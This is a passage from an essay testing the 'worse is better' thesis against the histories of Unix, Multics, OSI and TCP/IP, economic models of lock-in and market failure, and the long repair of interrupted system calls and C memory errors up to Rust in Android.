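Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices* describes some of the surviving paperwork. In December 1974 a university in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, obtained Unix for a $150 administrative fee and no royalty. It could use the system only for teaching and research, and had to keep the code confidential. The educational price was $400 in September 1983, and $800 for the newest version a few months later. A university that wanted to run its student records on Unix had to pay about $16,000. Businesses had to pay from early on, but it isn't clear how much. Cole remembers fees of a few thousand dollars, while *Any more details about this?*, a message on a Unix history mailing list, cites an early network document that puts the non-university licence at $20,000.

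Unix's low price probably wasn't decisive. DEC charged a few thousand dollars for an operating system, according to Cole, so a university that chose Unix saved about that much on a computer costing $50,000 or more. Cole installed Unix at a number of companies and found the commercial fees a small obstacle at most.

The source code seems to have mattered more. AT&T included it with the system but offered no warranty or support, because it wanted to stay out of the computer business. Users had to repair Unix themselves, and having the source made this possible. They also shared their repairs and additions. A university that wanted another's code would send a photocopy of the signature page of its AT&T licence to prove that it was allowed to see the code.

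Lecturers taught from the code as well. John Lions, at the University of New South Wales, produced a textbook containing the entire source of the sixth edition of Unix with a line-by-line commentary. AT&T restricted its circulation, so students around the world read photocopies of photocopies. Kelty argues that many of them came to see Unix as the model of an operating system, and some took that idea into computer companies. He attributes the large number of ports in the 1970s to a combination of low fees, access to the source code and the coherence of the design.

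This explanation could replace Gabriel's. If AT&T had been free to sell Unix in the usual way, it might have kept the source secret, and Unix might have been one commercial system among many. Nobody offered universities a more rigorous operating system for the PDP-11 on the same terms, so we can't know whether it would have spread as well. But the licence was more useful because Unix was simple. It allowed people to study Unix and move it to new machines, and the system was small enough to make that work manageable. Kelty notes that students could explore the whole of Unix in a semester or two.

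### The more secure system that lost

There is good evidence that Unix was less secure than one rival, Multics. In 1974 two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, described how they had broken into Multics. They had also planted a hidden entrance in its code, harmless as written, which the manufacturer, Honeywell, delivered to the Pentagon without noticing. They nevertheless judged the security design of Multics significantly better than that of other systems of the time. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell concluded that the operating systems then on sale were still less secure than Multics had been in the early 1970s. Both men had worked on Multics at MIT, so they may have been partial to it, but they gave specific technical reasons.

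Multics was better protected than Unix against buffer overflows, partly because of its programming language. Suppose a program reserves space for a name of 20 characters and somebody types 200. In C, a piece of text has no recorded length and continues until a special zero character marks its end. Unless the programmer has included a length check, the program copies all 200 characters and overwrites whatever lies next in memory. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can make the computer run instructions hidden among them. Multics was written mostly in PL/I, which requires the programmer to state a maximum length, and the compiled program automatically cuts the name off at 20 characters. The Multics hardware also prevented data from being run as instructions. Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of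 Multics security faults, whereas in 2002 they were among the most common ways of breaking into a computer.

Multics was large for its day. In 1973 its privileged core took up about 628 kilobytes, more than twice the memory that a PDP-11/34 could hold. Karger and Schell contrast this with 1,767 kilobytes for SELinux, a security module for Linux, which was modelled on Unix. The SELinux figure includes an example set of security rules but none of Linux itself. They call these numbers "quite inexact", and the two systems are almost thirty years apart. Even so, the comparison suggests that designing for security from the start needn't produce more code than adding it later. This didn't help Multics in the 1970s, because customers were comparing it with the small systems of their own time.

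In *Extracting the lessons of Multics*, Shapiro (2004) argues that Multics lost for economic reasons. He was responding to a talk by Earl Boebert, who had worked on Multics and blamed an American taste for "crap in a hurry". Multics solved the problems of 1964 well, but Honeywell didn't offer it commercially until 1973. It cost too much, and it assumed that an organisation would share one big central computer just as departments were starting to buy small ones of their own. It also relied on unusual hardware features that other manufacturers didn't adopt, so nobody could move it to cheaper machines, even though any user of the MIT system could read the source code.

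This is close to Gabriel's account of how the right thing loses, but Multics needed the expensive hardware because of the method its designers chose, not because security required it. Shapiro points out that later systems, such as KeyKOS, matched the security of Multics on ordinary microprocessors. The defeat of Multics is therefore better evidence against tying a product to one machine than against building it carefully.

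Waldo could answer that people who bought small computers in the 1970s didn't care about security, so by their measure Unix was better. Karger and Schell agree that developers thought security unimportant on such machines, but think the developers were mistaken. Once networks connected the computers, even a single-user machine needed protection. A buyer can be satisfied with a product for years and then need something it lacks and a rival had. Unix was worse when judged by the later needs of its own users, not by the taste of experts.

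Sales don't always show what buyers want, either. Karger and Schell report that software companies said customers wouldn't pay for high security, while customers said no mainstream product had ever offered it. If the customers were right, we can learn very little from their purchases about how much they valued security.

### The internet and its official rival

The nearest thing to an open contest was between two sets of network protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data. The internet uses one of them, TCP/IP. An international committee began designing the other, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), in the late 1970s. The historian Andrew Russell describes their rivalry in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013).

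OSI was more complete and more formal. Its designers divided communication into seven layers, from the cable up to programs such as email, and every standard had to pass through four stages of approval. Computer engineers wanted to send each packet of data independently, while telephone engineers preferred to set up a connection first, as in a phone call. The committee couldn't agree, so it included both, which made OSI larger and more complicated. The committee published the overall model in 1984.

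Governments favored OSI over TCP/IP. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every country's government opposed adopting the internet protocols, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. Even the United States, which had paid for TCP/IP, announced in 1988 that after August 1990 its agencies must buy computers that used OSI. But OSI developed so slowly that its supporters lost patience, and by the mid-1990s TCP/IP had become the standard in practice.

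Internet engineers, by contrast, worked by "rough consensus and running code", as David Clark, one of their leaders, put it in 1992. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that, to a customer, TCP/IP was free and ready to load, while OSI was "much more architectured, much more complete, much more elaborate", but expensive.

That sounds like Gabriel's thesis in the words of a buyer, and some evidence from the winning side suggests that OSI was better in at least one respect. By 1992 the internet was running into limits on addresses and routing that the designers of TCP/IP hadn't foreseen. Several of its leaders proposed borrowing a protocol from OSI, and the engineers rebelled. Russell presents this as prejudice against anything from OSI. Dave Crocker (2013), who was on the internet's engineering steering group at the time, called that a gross mischaracterisation on an internet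 history mailing list. By his account, the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of being chosen on its merits, and people were angry because a senior board had picked it before they had finished comparing the candidates.

But OSI is a poor example of the right thing, because its designers accepted two conflicting methods to keep the peace, the sort of inconsistency Gabriel's careful designer would refuse. Bourbaki's doubt that anyone had ever built a pure example applies here. The contest was also uneven, because manufacturers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards, while the American government had spent years subsidising TCP/IP. It paid researchers to add the protocols to popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix, and in January 1983 it made everyone on its own research network switch to them.

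Noel Chiappa (2013), writing to the same mailing list as Crocker, found Russell's history accurate but thought it gave too much weight to the committees. He argued that TCP/IP already had users, and that people join a network to reach the others on it. If he is right, TCP/IP might have won even if it had been the more complicated of the two.

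## When an early product beats a better one

Chiappa attributes the success of TCP/IP to the fact that it already had users. This is one of several explanations that economists offer for how an early or inferior product can win, and people who say "worse is better" often don't distinguish between them.

An early product can beat a better one for at least four reasons. The company may benefit from being first. Its product may become more useful as more people adopt it, and those people may then find it hard to leave. The company may find it cheaper to sell a faulty product now and repair it later than to wait. Or buyers may be unable to tell good products from bad ones, so nobody will pay extra for a good one. All four can occur in the same market, but a careful rival's best response depends on which one it faces. Cutting its price can make up for having fewer users, but if buyers cannot judge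 quality, a lower price only makes its product resemble the bad ones.

### Being first

Gabriel had evidence when he called "first-to-market wins" a misconception. Most research up to the early 1990s found that pioneers did better, but much of it used PIMS, a database in which businesses described themselves. In one sample of 371 consumer-goods businesses, the self-described pioneers had an average market share of 29 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for early followers and 12 per cent for late entrants.

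*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) found three faults with such figures. The database covered only businesses that had survived, so a pioneer that went bankrupt dropped out of the average. One person at each business reported when it had entered the market, and that person might have known little about events decades earlier. The question was also loose, asking only whether the business had been "one of the pioneers". Some 52 per cent said that it had, including businesses that competed directly with each other. Gabriel's slides give the example of Procter & Gamble, which boasted of creating the American market for disposable nappies but entered it in 1961, a quarter of a century after a brand called Chux.

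Golder and Tellis used accounts written at the time to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and counted only the first firm to sell in each category as its pioneer. According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), they searched 1,500 articles and 275 books. Almost half of the pioneers had failed (47 per cent, according to the newspaper). According to an Economist summary that Gabriel copied onto his slides, pioneers still led only 11 per cent of the markets, and the survivors had an average share of 10 per cent. The most successful firms had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer and held about three times its share. The gap was much shorter in mainframe computers, where Remington-Rand made the first sale in 1951 and IBM entered in 1953. IBM dominated the market by 1955.

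A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times thought the estimated failure rate was too high, because many start-ups disappear when their owners sell them at a profit. Such sales would make pioneering more rewarding for founders than the figure suggests, but they wouldn't make the pioneer's product the winner. Late entrants can also overtake pioneers by improving the product. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) gives the example of Gillette, which passed the pioneering razor brand, Star, through a series of innovations.

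Many of the 50 categories were goods like colas and nappies, which don't become more useful when more people buy the same brand. The study is therefore good evidence that being first usually isn't enough by itself, but it is a poor test of whether an early lead matters in software, where a product often becomes more useful as more people use it.

Gabriel still counted early release as an advantage, writing on the same slides that a product that is quick to develop can become the standard in a new market. The two claims are consistent if "early" refers to the mass market rather than the invention. He advised companies to choose technology that had left the laboratory at least ten years before, look for a change that made many people want it, and then release a minimal product quickly. Ampex pioneered the video recorder in 1956 but sold only a few, at about $50,000 each. Sony, JVC and Matsushita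 spent twenty years working towards one that would cost $500. Unix wasn't first either, since people had been using time-sharing systems for years when Thompson began it.

### What a lead in users is worth

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how a lead can decide a market. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars arrive before there is a rule about which side of the road to use. Every driver does better on the side that most others have chosen, so once one side gets ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road at the right moment, the remaining drivers choose it too. The winning side can't be predicted beforehand and needn't be the better one.

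His formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of buyer, R and S. R buyers prefer A on its merits, and S buyers prefer B. They come to the market one at a time, and the next buyer is always equally likely to be of either kind. Each has to buy immediately because their old machine has worn out, and then keeps what they bought. The benefit to each buyer depends on the technology itself and on how many people already use it.

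| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S buyer | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already bought each technology, and r and s are the value that each additional user adds for R buyers and S buyers. The terms aR, bR, aS and bS are the value of each technology to each kind of buyer when it has no other users. R buyers prefer A, so aR is greater than bR, and S buyers prefer B, so bS is greater than aS. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later exposition, uses this table to find the point at which buyers abandon their own preference.

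Suppose A came out first. An S buyer, who thinks B is the better technology, will buy it only if

```
bS + s × nB  >  aS + s × nA
```

which is the same as

```
bS − aS  >  s × (nA − nB)
```

A later, better product wins a buyer only if its advantage in quality is worth more to that buyer than the early product's lead in users. The value of that lead is the number of extra users multiplied by what each one is worth to the buyer.

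An early product's growing lead in users can set a deadline for a better rival. Suppose every buyer thinks the careful rival's product is worth 20 dollars more than the early one, but values each 1,000 users of lead at 1 dollar. If the early product gains 2,000 users a month, its lead is worth 2 dollars after one month and 20 dollars after ten, so the rival has ten months to launch. If the rival launches after six months, the lead is worth 12 dollars, so new buyers prefer the rival by 8 dollars and the lead starts to shrink. If it launches after twelve, the lead is worth 24 dollars, so new buyers choose the early product and add to its lead. Nobody buys the rival's product, even though it is still better by 20 dollars.

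The time the rival has is its quality advantage divided by the value that the early product's lead gains each month. An advantage of 40 dollars would give the rival twenty months instead of ten. With the original advantage, an early product that grew twice as fast would cut the ten months to five. If buyers don't care how many other people use the product, the rival has no deadline, which is one reason so many of the pioneers in Golder and Tellis's sample lost.

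Most real markets are less harsh on latecomers than this example. Arthur assumed that nobody could manipulate prices, but companies do. A rival that arrives after twelve months can win the next buyer with a discount of just over 4 dollars, and it needs smaller discounts after that as it gains users. It can also make its product work with the early one, so that its buyers benefit from both groups of users. The value of extra users may tail off too, and Arthur noted that two technologies can then share a market. But people may choose what they expect others to choose. Arthur warned in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the published version of the model, that such expectations can make lock-in worse, even when they are rational.

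All of this concerns first-time buyers. Someone who already owns the early product also has to switch, which can mean converting files or learning new commands. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson cites a result from network economics that a company's customers are worth, in total, what it would cost them all to switch. If 1,000 customers would each have to spend 150 dollars to switch, they are worth about 150,000 dollars to the company.

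Arthur was mainly interested in chance. In his model, neither technology is better for everybody, and which one takes the market depends on luck. Suppose R buyers think A is worth 10 dollars more, S buyers think B is worth 20 dollars more, and a lead of 1,000 users is again worth 1 dollar to both groups. Even S buyers choose A once it is more than 20,000 users ahead, and even R buyers choose B once it is more than 10,000 ahead. The lead rises and falls until it passes one of those points, and from then on every buyer makes the same choice. From an even start, A wins one time in three, because it needs twice as large a lead as B does. If A starts 10,000 users ahead, it wins two times in three.

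If everyone agreed that B was better and both products went on sale on the same day, the first buyer would choose B and so would every later buyer. An inferior product can therefore win only if it has a head start or buyers disagree about which product is better. Arthur adds that even a unanimous choice can turn out badly if the rejected technology would have improved faster with use. The model supports only the later steps of Gabriel's argument, because it doesn't depend on how the early product got its lead.

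Companies took the theory as advice. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems: "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas."

### Gambler's ruin and the Macintosh

Gabriel had a simpler argument for why the smaller competitor loses. In *Money Through Innovation Reconsidered*, he compared a market to two players flipping a fair coin. The loser of each flip gives the other player a penny, until one of them has none left. Mathematicians call this gambler's ruin, and Gabriel thought it applied to any business in which companies use up resources to compete. He used it to partly explain why Apple's Macintosh had only 10 to 15 per cent of the personal computer market about ten years after its launch, although he considered the Macintosh "clearly superior" to machines running Microsoft's DOS.

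His arithmetic is right for a fair coin. A player who starts with 30 of the 100 pennies neither gains nor loses on average, so still has 30 on average when the game ends. The game ends with the player holding either all 100 pennies or none, so the player must win 30 per cent of the time.

But a superior product ought to have a better than even chance of winning each customer. Call the player's chance of winning a flip p and the chance of losing it q. A player who starts with k of the N pennies then wins the whole game with probability

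```
(1 − (q/p)^k) / (1 − (q/p)^N)
```

If p is 0.52, then q is 0.48 and q/p is about 0.923. Its 30th power is 0.091 and its 100th power is 0.0003, so the chance of winning is 0.909 divided by 0.9997, or about 91 per cent. An edge of two percentage points on each flip turns the likely loser into a strong favourite. A player with only 10 pennies would win 55 per cent of the time.

The total number of pennies also matters when the coin is weighted. With a fair coin, a player's chance of winning depends only on their share, so 300 pennies out of 1,000 are no better than 30 out of 100. With the weighted coin, the player who has 300 out of 1,000 loses about once in 27 billion games. Gabriel told his readers to imagine "a jillion" pennies, and a small share does the least harm to a player with any edge when the total is that large.

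Gambler's ruin therefore can't explain how a superior Macintosh lost. If its superiority made people even slightly more likely to buy it, starting with a smaller pile of pennies should have been no great handicap, unless the pile was tiny. Either buyers didn't care about the ways it was better, or something else made them more likely to choose DOS. Gabriel himself listed several things that would have done so. Microsoft licensed DOS to all the makers of PC clones, which gave buyers a range of prices, while Apple licensed nothing until 1995. IBM had influence with the departments that bought computers for large companies. Software firms wrote for DOS first because more people had it. This last advantage is the kind of lead in users that Arthur modelled. Gambler's ruin leaves it out, because the odds of each toss stay the same however many pennies a player has.

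The argument still has some force for very small companies. A player with 3 pennies out of 100 goes broke 79 per cent of the time, even with the 52 per cent coin, because a short run of bad luck is enough. Something like this happened to Royal Crown, which pioneered diet cola for the general public in the early 1960s. PepsiCo and Coca-Cola used the money from their other colas to crush it. Between two large companies, however, the game may last too long to matter. If each starts with a million pennies and the coin is fair, the game takes a trillion flips on average, or more than 30,000 years at one flip a second. Gabriel's slides nevertheless used gambler's ruin to pick Microsoft over Sun in the contest for Java, which Microsoft didn't win.

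### Selling first and fixing later

Even a company with no competitors can have a reason to release a faulty program. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that decides when to release a program and how much to invest in repairing it afterwards. The earlier it releases the program, the more bugs remain. The model depends on a peculiarity of software: once a company has written a patch, it can repair any number of copies for almost nothing.

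Suppose a patch costs 50,000 dollars to write. That is 50 dollars per customer for a company with 1,000 customers, and five cents for a company with a million. A carmaker that has to replace a 100-dollar part pays 100 dollars per car no matter how many cars it sold. In the model, a larger market therefore leads a software company to release earlier and with more bugs, but does not affect the quality of physical goods.

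Releasing a program early, with more bugs, doesn't necessarily leave customers worse off. In the 2006 journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist releases its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, presumably because customers would get part of the benefit of an earlier release and the company ignores that part. The 2003 version adds a second company. The company that offers customers more value then releases its program earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first. Its customers still do better, because they can start using the program sooner and the company invests more in patches.

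Arora and colleagues agree with Gabriel about when to release, but their reason is that bugs can be patched later, not that the program is simple. Patches can repair a large, complicated program as well as a small one, so their explanation may fit Netscape's hurried browser better than Gabriel's does. It fits poorly with Gabriel's later demand for a bug-free first release, since a company following the patching model would release its program with some bugs.

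The model covers only faults that a patch can fix. It also leaves open whether companies will deliver the expected patches after the sale, when customers have little power to make them.

### Faults that other people pay for

Anderson used these ideas to explain why so much software was insecure. In the software market, he argued, a program is worth more when more people use it, the first copy costs a great deal and further copies almost nothing, and users find it expensive to switch. Together these features tend to leave one company with most of the market, so it is very important to enter early. He described the "Microsoft philosophy" as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Anderson thought this approach was perfectly rational in many such markets, though cynics attributed it to Bill Gates's character.

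Besides haste, he points to the need to attract programmers. A company that wants its operating system to dominate needs them to write applications for it, and they matter even more than the users. Strict security makes their work harder, so the company will leave it out or make it easy to avoid. Windows 95 had little security. Windows NT had proper access controls, but most applications ran with an administrator's privileges or needed equally powerful services, so the controls often did nothing. This saved programmers some effort but left users to deal with the results. Because the insecure design itself attracted programmers, a company would still have had little reason to change it after winning the market.

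Anderson claims more broadly that security tends to be bad where the people who could improve it don't suffer when it fails. His best example comes from banking. When a customer of an American bank disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. The European banks became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. The American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.

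Sometimes a product's flaws harm people other than the buyer or seller, and economists call this harm an externality. In early 2000 attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian remarked that people might happily spend 100 dollars to protect their own computer, but would hardly spend 1 dollar to stop it from attacking Amazon. A safer product has no advantage with such buyers, even if it is available from the start, costs the same as its rival and works with everything they own. Gabriel's argument doesn't deal with this case, because his users put up with faults that affected them in exchange for something they wanted.

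### Buyers who cannot see quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how bad products can drive out good ones even though buyers want the good ones and would pay for them. In Anderson's numerical version, a town has 200 used cars for sale. Half are good cars worth $3,000 each, and half are lemons worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which.

A buyer with an even chance of getting a good car or a lemon will offer 2,000 dollars. Nobody who owns a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain on offer. Once buyers find this out, the price drops to 1,000 dollars. No good cars are sold, although some buyers would gladly have paid 3,000 dollars for a car they knew was good.

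The maker of the good product can't recover the cost of making it good, and so stops making it. This can happen even when the worse product has no head start, network of users or simple design. Anderson thought this was happening with security products, and it would explain the stand-off over high security that Karger and Schell reported between software companies and their customers.

It applies much more strongly to functions that work incorrectly than to missing ones. Buyers soon notice a missing function, so a maker who adds it can charge for it. Buyers will therefore press companies to add functions rather than reduce hidden mistakes, which is nearly the reverse of what Gabriel came to recommend.

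The obvious remedy is to have an expert test the product and tell buyers the results. In Anderson's view, this worked tolerably under the American government's Orange Book scheme because the government both ran the tests and relied on the results. Under later schemes, including the international Common Criteria, the seller paid for the test and could shop around for the tester who asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such tests and said that the scheme had not proved satisfactory in any of them. Even when managers know a product is second-rate, they often choose it because it comes from a well-known company and nobody will sack them for that if it fails.

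### Which products won

Anderson admitted that economists disagree about network effects, and referred his readers to Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two of the chief sceptics. They first attacked the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur had called it "manifestly inefficient" for touch-typing, and mentioned a report that typists were 35 per cent faster on the layout August Dvorak invented in 1932. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) replied that the best-known evidence for Dvorak's keyboard, a wartime US Navy trial, was poorly controlled, and that Dvorak himself had probably taken part in it. A more careful government study in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, QWERTY has kept its position for a century mainly because no rival has been much better.

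Their book *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999) compared software ratings in computer magazines with market shares over time. Lotus 1-2-3 had dominated spreadsheets on DOS, and a great many files depended on it. When reviewers began to prefer Microsoft's Excel, Excel overtook it within a few years. Word overtook WordPerfect in much the same way. In personal finance, reviewers preferred Quicken to Microsoft's own program, and Quicken kept its lead against a much richer company, which is another case that gambler's ruin doesn't explain well.

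Microsoft also owned Windows, so the quality of Excel and Word may not have been their only advantage. Liebowitz and Margolis answered that both programs had done well first on the Macintosh, where Microsoft didn't control the operating system. That is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the problem, because Excel and Word passed their rivals while customers were moving from DOS to Windows. People who have to replace their software anyway are freer than usual to choose a different product.

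Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009), in *Does Quality Win?*, made a similar comparison across 19 categories of personal computer products and services, again using quality ratings from published reviews. Tellis had also worked on the study of pioneers. Market leadership changed often, and it tended to change after a different product became the best in quality. The best products dominated, not the first to enter. Network effects mattered as well, but on the whole they strengthened the effect of quality. They protect a leader at first, but once a better product overcomes that protection, they speed up the leader's decline. In the example with the ten-month deadline, a rival that arrives after six months wins the next buyer, and each buyer it wins makes it more attractive to the one after.

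These two studies are the best evidence against the popular version of "worse is better". In ordinary software markets, having more users seldom protected a product for long once reviewers could see that another was better. The studies are less damaging to Gabriel's own version. He expected successful products to improve, and a product that won by its fifth release may well have been small and crude in its first. Neither study measured how simple the programs were to build, so, like the Unix example, they can't test his thesis. The reviewers also knew which products were popular, which may have influenced their ratings, and they could judge speed and convenience much better than hidden faults. Products that won on the qualities reviewers measured may still have been poor in other ways.

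Programming languages, which Gabriel cared about most, look rather different. *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption* (Meyerovich and Rabkin, 2013) combined records of more than 200,000 projects on SourceForge, a site for sharing open-source software, with surveys of 1,000 to 13,000 programmers. The programmers mostly chose a language based on its libraries of ready-made code, the code they already had, and their own or their colleagues' experience. The language's own qualities, including speed, reliability and simplicity of rules, mattered less. Among those qualities, programmers cared more about how easily they could express what they wanted than about correctness.

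Much of this fits Gabriel's argument. A language that spreads early collects libraries and existing code, and programmers who put correctness second resemble the users in his essay, who have learnt to expect less than the right thing. But Gabriel also thought people preferred C because they could see how much work each line gave the machine, and the surveys provide little evidence for that kind of explanation. A language that had gathered its libraries in another way, such as through a large company's backing, would have had the same appeal.

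Arthur's model doesn't fit perfectly either. A few languages accounted for most use, but many others survived with small followings, and programmers kept learning new languages and forgetting old ones throughout their careers. Few programmers seem to have been locked in for good. But the surveys record what programmers said about their choices, and people may remember a decision as more practical than it was.

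## Whether the flaws are repaired after adoption

In the last step of Gabriel's mechanism, the many users of a now widespread simple system press for improvements, and somebody makes them. The interrupted system call, his example of poor Unix engineering, is a good test of this step because programmers have been repairing it for more than forty years.

### Forty years of the interrupted call

In 7th Edition Unix, released in 1979, an interrupted system call failed with an error, and the programmer had to write code to retry it. Berkeley's programmers changed this in 4.2BSD, released in 1983, which restarted an interrupted call automatically if it had not yet transferred any data.

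Some people immediately wanted the error back, because a program waiting for someone to type a line now went straight back to waiting after an interrupt. In *A Simple Way to Interrupt System Calls Under 4.2 BSD*, Donn Seeley (1983) offered a routine that changed the stored program counter so that the call appeared to fail. He called the routine "completely and utterly non-portable". Harris (1984), in *4.2 BSD Signals*, ran into the same problem with a program for reading network news, whose interrupt key stopped working properly.

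Berkeley soon let programs turn restarting off for any kind of interruption, as the 1985 BSD manual page explains. AT&T's System V, the other main branch of Unix, still returned the error, so a program that worked on one branch could fail on the other. In *SysV Signals and System Calls*, Quan (1988) tried to answer a question from a team with this problem. They had written a large program on Sun workstations and had to move it to System V, where their timers would make its system calls fail. The repair had made programs written for Unix harder to port, although Unix's builders had left the flaw in to keep the system itself small and easy to port.

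POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, lets the programmer choose whether interrupted calls restart. A program that sets up an interrupt routine can add a flag called SA_RESTART, and the system will then restart many of them. In the 2008 edition, 25 years after Berkeley's repair, the standard's editors moved the flag from an optional part of the standard into the base, as the Austin Group notes in its bug tracker.

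On Linux, according to the *signal(7)* man page, calls that sleep or that wait for any of several connections always fail when the program handles a signal, even with the flag set. Repeating such a call can be wrong. If a program asks to wait for up to a minute and a signal arrives every fifty seconds, a loop that starts the minute again each time will never end.

Closing a file is worse. Linux closes the file even when it reports an interruption, so the program must not try again. Another part of the program may by then have opened a different file under the same number, and Android's *EINTR*, a note for programmers, warns that a second attempt could close that file instead. HP-UX, another Unix, keeps the file open after an interruption, so the program must try again. The POSIX committee adopted HP-UX's behaviour in 2024, which put Linux and many other systems in breach of the standard,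 as the Linux man-pages' *close(2)* page points out.

The most complete repairs came from people who design programming languages. Perl, Java and Go repeat interrupted system calls automatically. At first Python didn't, although Ronacher (2010), in *Interrupted system calls are not retried*, argued on its bug tracker that it always should. Natali and Stinner (2014), in *PEP 475*, pointed out that even a program that only printed "Hello World" needed a retry loop to be safe. Python's maintainers had been adding these loops by hand, and usually needed several years to cover one module. Under PEP 475, Python runs the interrupt routine and then repeats the call with whatever remains of its time limit, unless the routine raised an error.

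Rauhamaa (2014), in *RFC*, objected that applications often want the interruption. Natali and Stinner accepted that a program relying on the old error would hang, but doubted that any such program existed, because it would already have been unreliable. Python's developers added the change in February 2015, four and a half years after Ronacher's message and more than thirty years after 4.2BSD.

C programmers still have to write the loop that retries an interrupted system call, or use a ready-made version of it. Android's maintainers could hide the problem inside their C library, as they do for Java, but some programmers interrupt calls on purpose to stop another part of the program while it is waiting. Java's own implementation does this too. Programmers whose language retries calls for them also lose that protection when they bypass its libraries. The release notes for Go 1.14 warn that programs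 making system calls directly will get more interruption errors, because the new version uses signals to share out processor time.

### Memory errors in C

C's lack of memory safety has done far more damage. In a memory-safe language, a program can't read or write outside the pieces of memory it is supposed to be using. C programs can, and the buffer overflows that Multics largely avoided are the best-known result. An overflow can do harm even if the attacker never gets any instructions of their own to run:

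```c
struct { char name[8]; char is_admin; } user;

user.is_admin = 0;
strcpy(user.name, typed);
```

This program reserves eight bytes for a name. The next byte, `is_admin`, holds zero for an ordinary user and anything else for an administrator. `strcpy` copies whatever the user typed, plus a zero that marks the end of the text. "Gabriel" has seven letters, so with the zero it fits exactly. If somebody types nine characters, the ninth overwrites `is_admin` and makes that person an administrator. As with the retry loop, the programmer has to remember the length check every time.

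In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the internet. One of its methods was to send 536 characters to a Berkeley Unix service that had reserved room for 512. The service read its input with `gets`, a standard C function that can't be given a limit on how much to read, so nobody can use it safely on input from strangers. The worm is usually estimated to have infected 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet, though this was little better than a guess. The C standards committee removed `gets` from the language in 2011, 23 years after the worm.

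Memory errors have been the largest source of security faults in Android since its first release, according to Android's documentation. Jeff Vander Stoep of Google wrote in 2025 that they normally account for 70 per cent of security faults across the industry.

The committee could remove `gets` because a safer function already did the same job, but it can't remove the underlying weakness in the same way. When a C program passes `user.name` to a function, the function receives only the address of the first byte, with no record that the name occupies eight bytes. For the program to check every access, the compiler would have to store a length with each address. Addresses would then take up more memory, every data structure containing one would change layout, and newly compiled programs could no longer exchange data with libraries compiled under the old rules. Programmers would have to recompile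 all of those libraries together and repair any code that relied on the old layouts. Berkeley's programmers had an easier task because their system still had a record of which call it had interrupted, whereas a C compiler can't recover a length that the program never recorded.

### Rust in Android

Google has left most of Android's old C and C++ in place and writes much of its new code in Rust. Rust is used for the same kind of low-level work, but its compiler rejects many unsafe uses of memory, and the compiled program checks array bounds as it runs. Programmers can mark code as "unsafe" for operations the compiler can't verify, such as calling a C library.

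The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Their number fell as well as their share, so the lower share is not merely the result of an increase in other kinds of fault.

Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. Vander Stoep calls this a reduction of more than a thousandfold. The comparison favours Rust, because the C and C++ code is older and people have had longer to find its vulnerabilities. Even if nine out of ten Rust vulnerabilities were still undiscovered, the rate would be 2 per million, one five-hundredth of the figure for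 C and C++.

The one fault was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust code, and Google's programmers caught it before any public release. Attackers could not have exploited it anyway, because Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with guard areas that crash the program when anything writes to them.

Vander Stoep also claims that Rust, the safer language, is now the faster one to work in. Google compared similarly sized changes to Android by its own developers, many of whom use both languages. Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as those in the other language.

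These are good figures, but nobody assigned changes to Rust or C++ at random. A C++ change may be more likely to touch old code that much else depends on, and such code is harder to change in any language. Google also counted only the work on each change, not what it had spent on training, tools and libraries before Rust became so convenient. Vander Stoep suspects that growing expertise explains much of the improvement in review times between 2023 and 2024. He also helped to promote the policy he is reporting on.

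The figures weaken the common assumption that a more careful design must slow developers down. Much of the time developers save by writing code in C++ seems to go into reviewing it and rolling it back later. But Gabriel's claim was about how systems first spread, and there C keeps its advantage, since a Rust compiler is much harder to write than a C compiler and would never have fitted on Thompson's PDP-7. Pressure from C's many users also did not make C a safe language, and Android became safer because its developers started using a different one.

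### Rewriting with AI

Replacing old code is much more expensive than choosing a better language for new code. Software companies have generally avoided large rewrites because a team can spend a year on one and end up with a program that does exactly what the old one did. Jarred Sumner's experience in 2026 suggests that AI is changing this.

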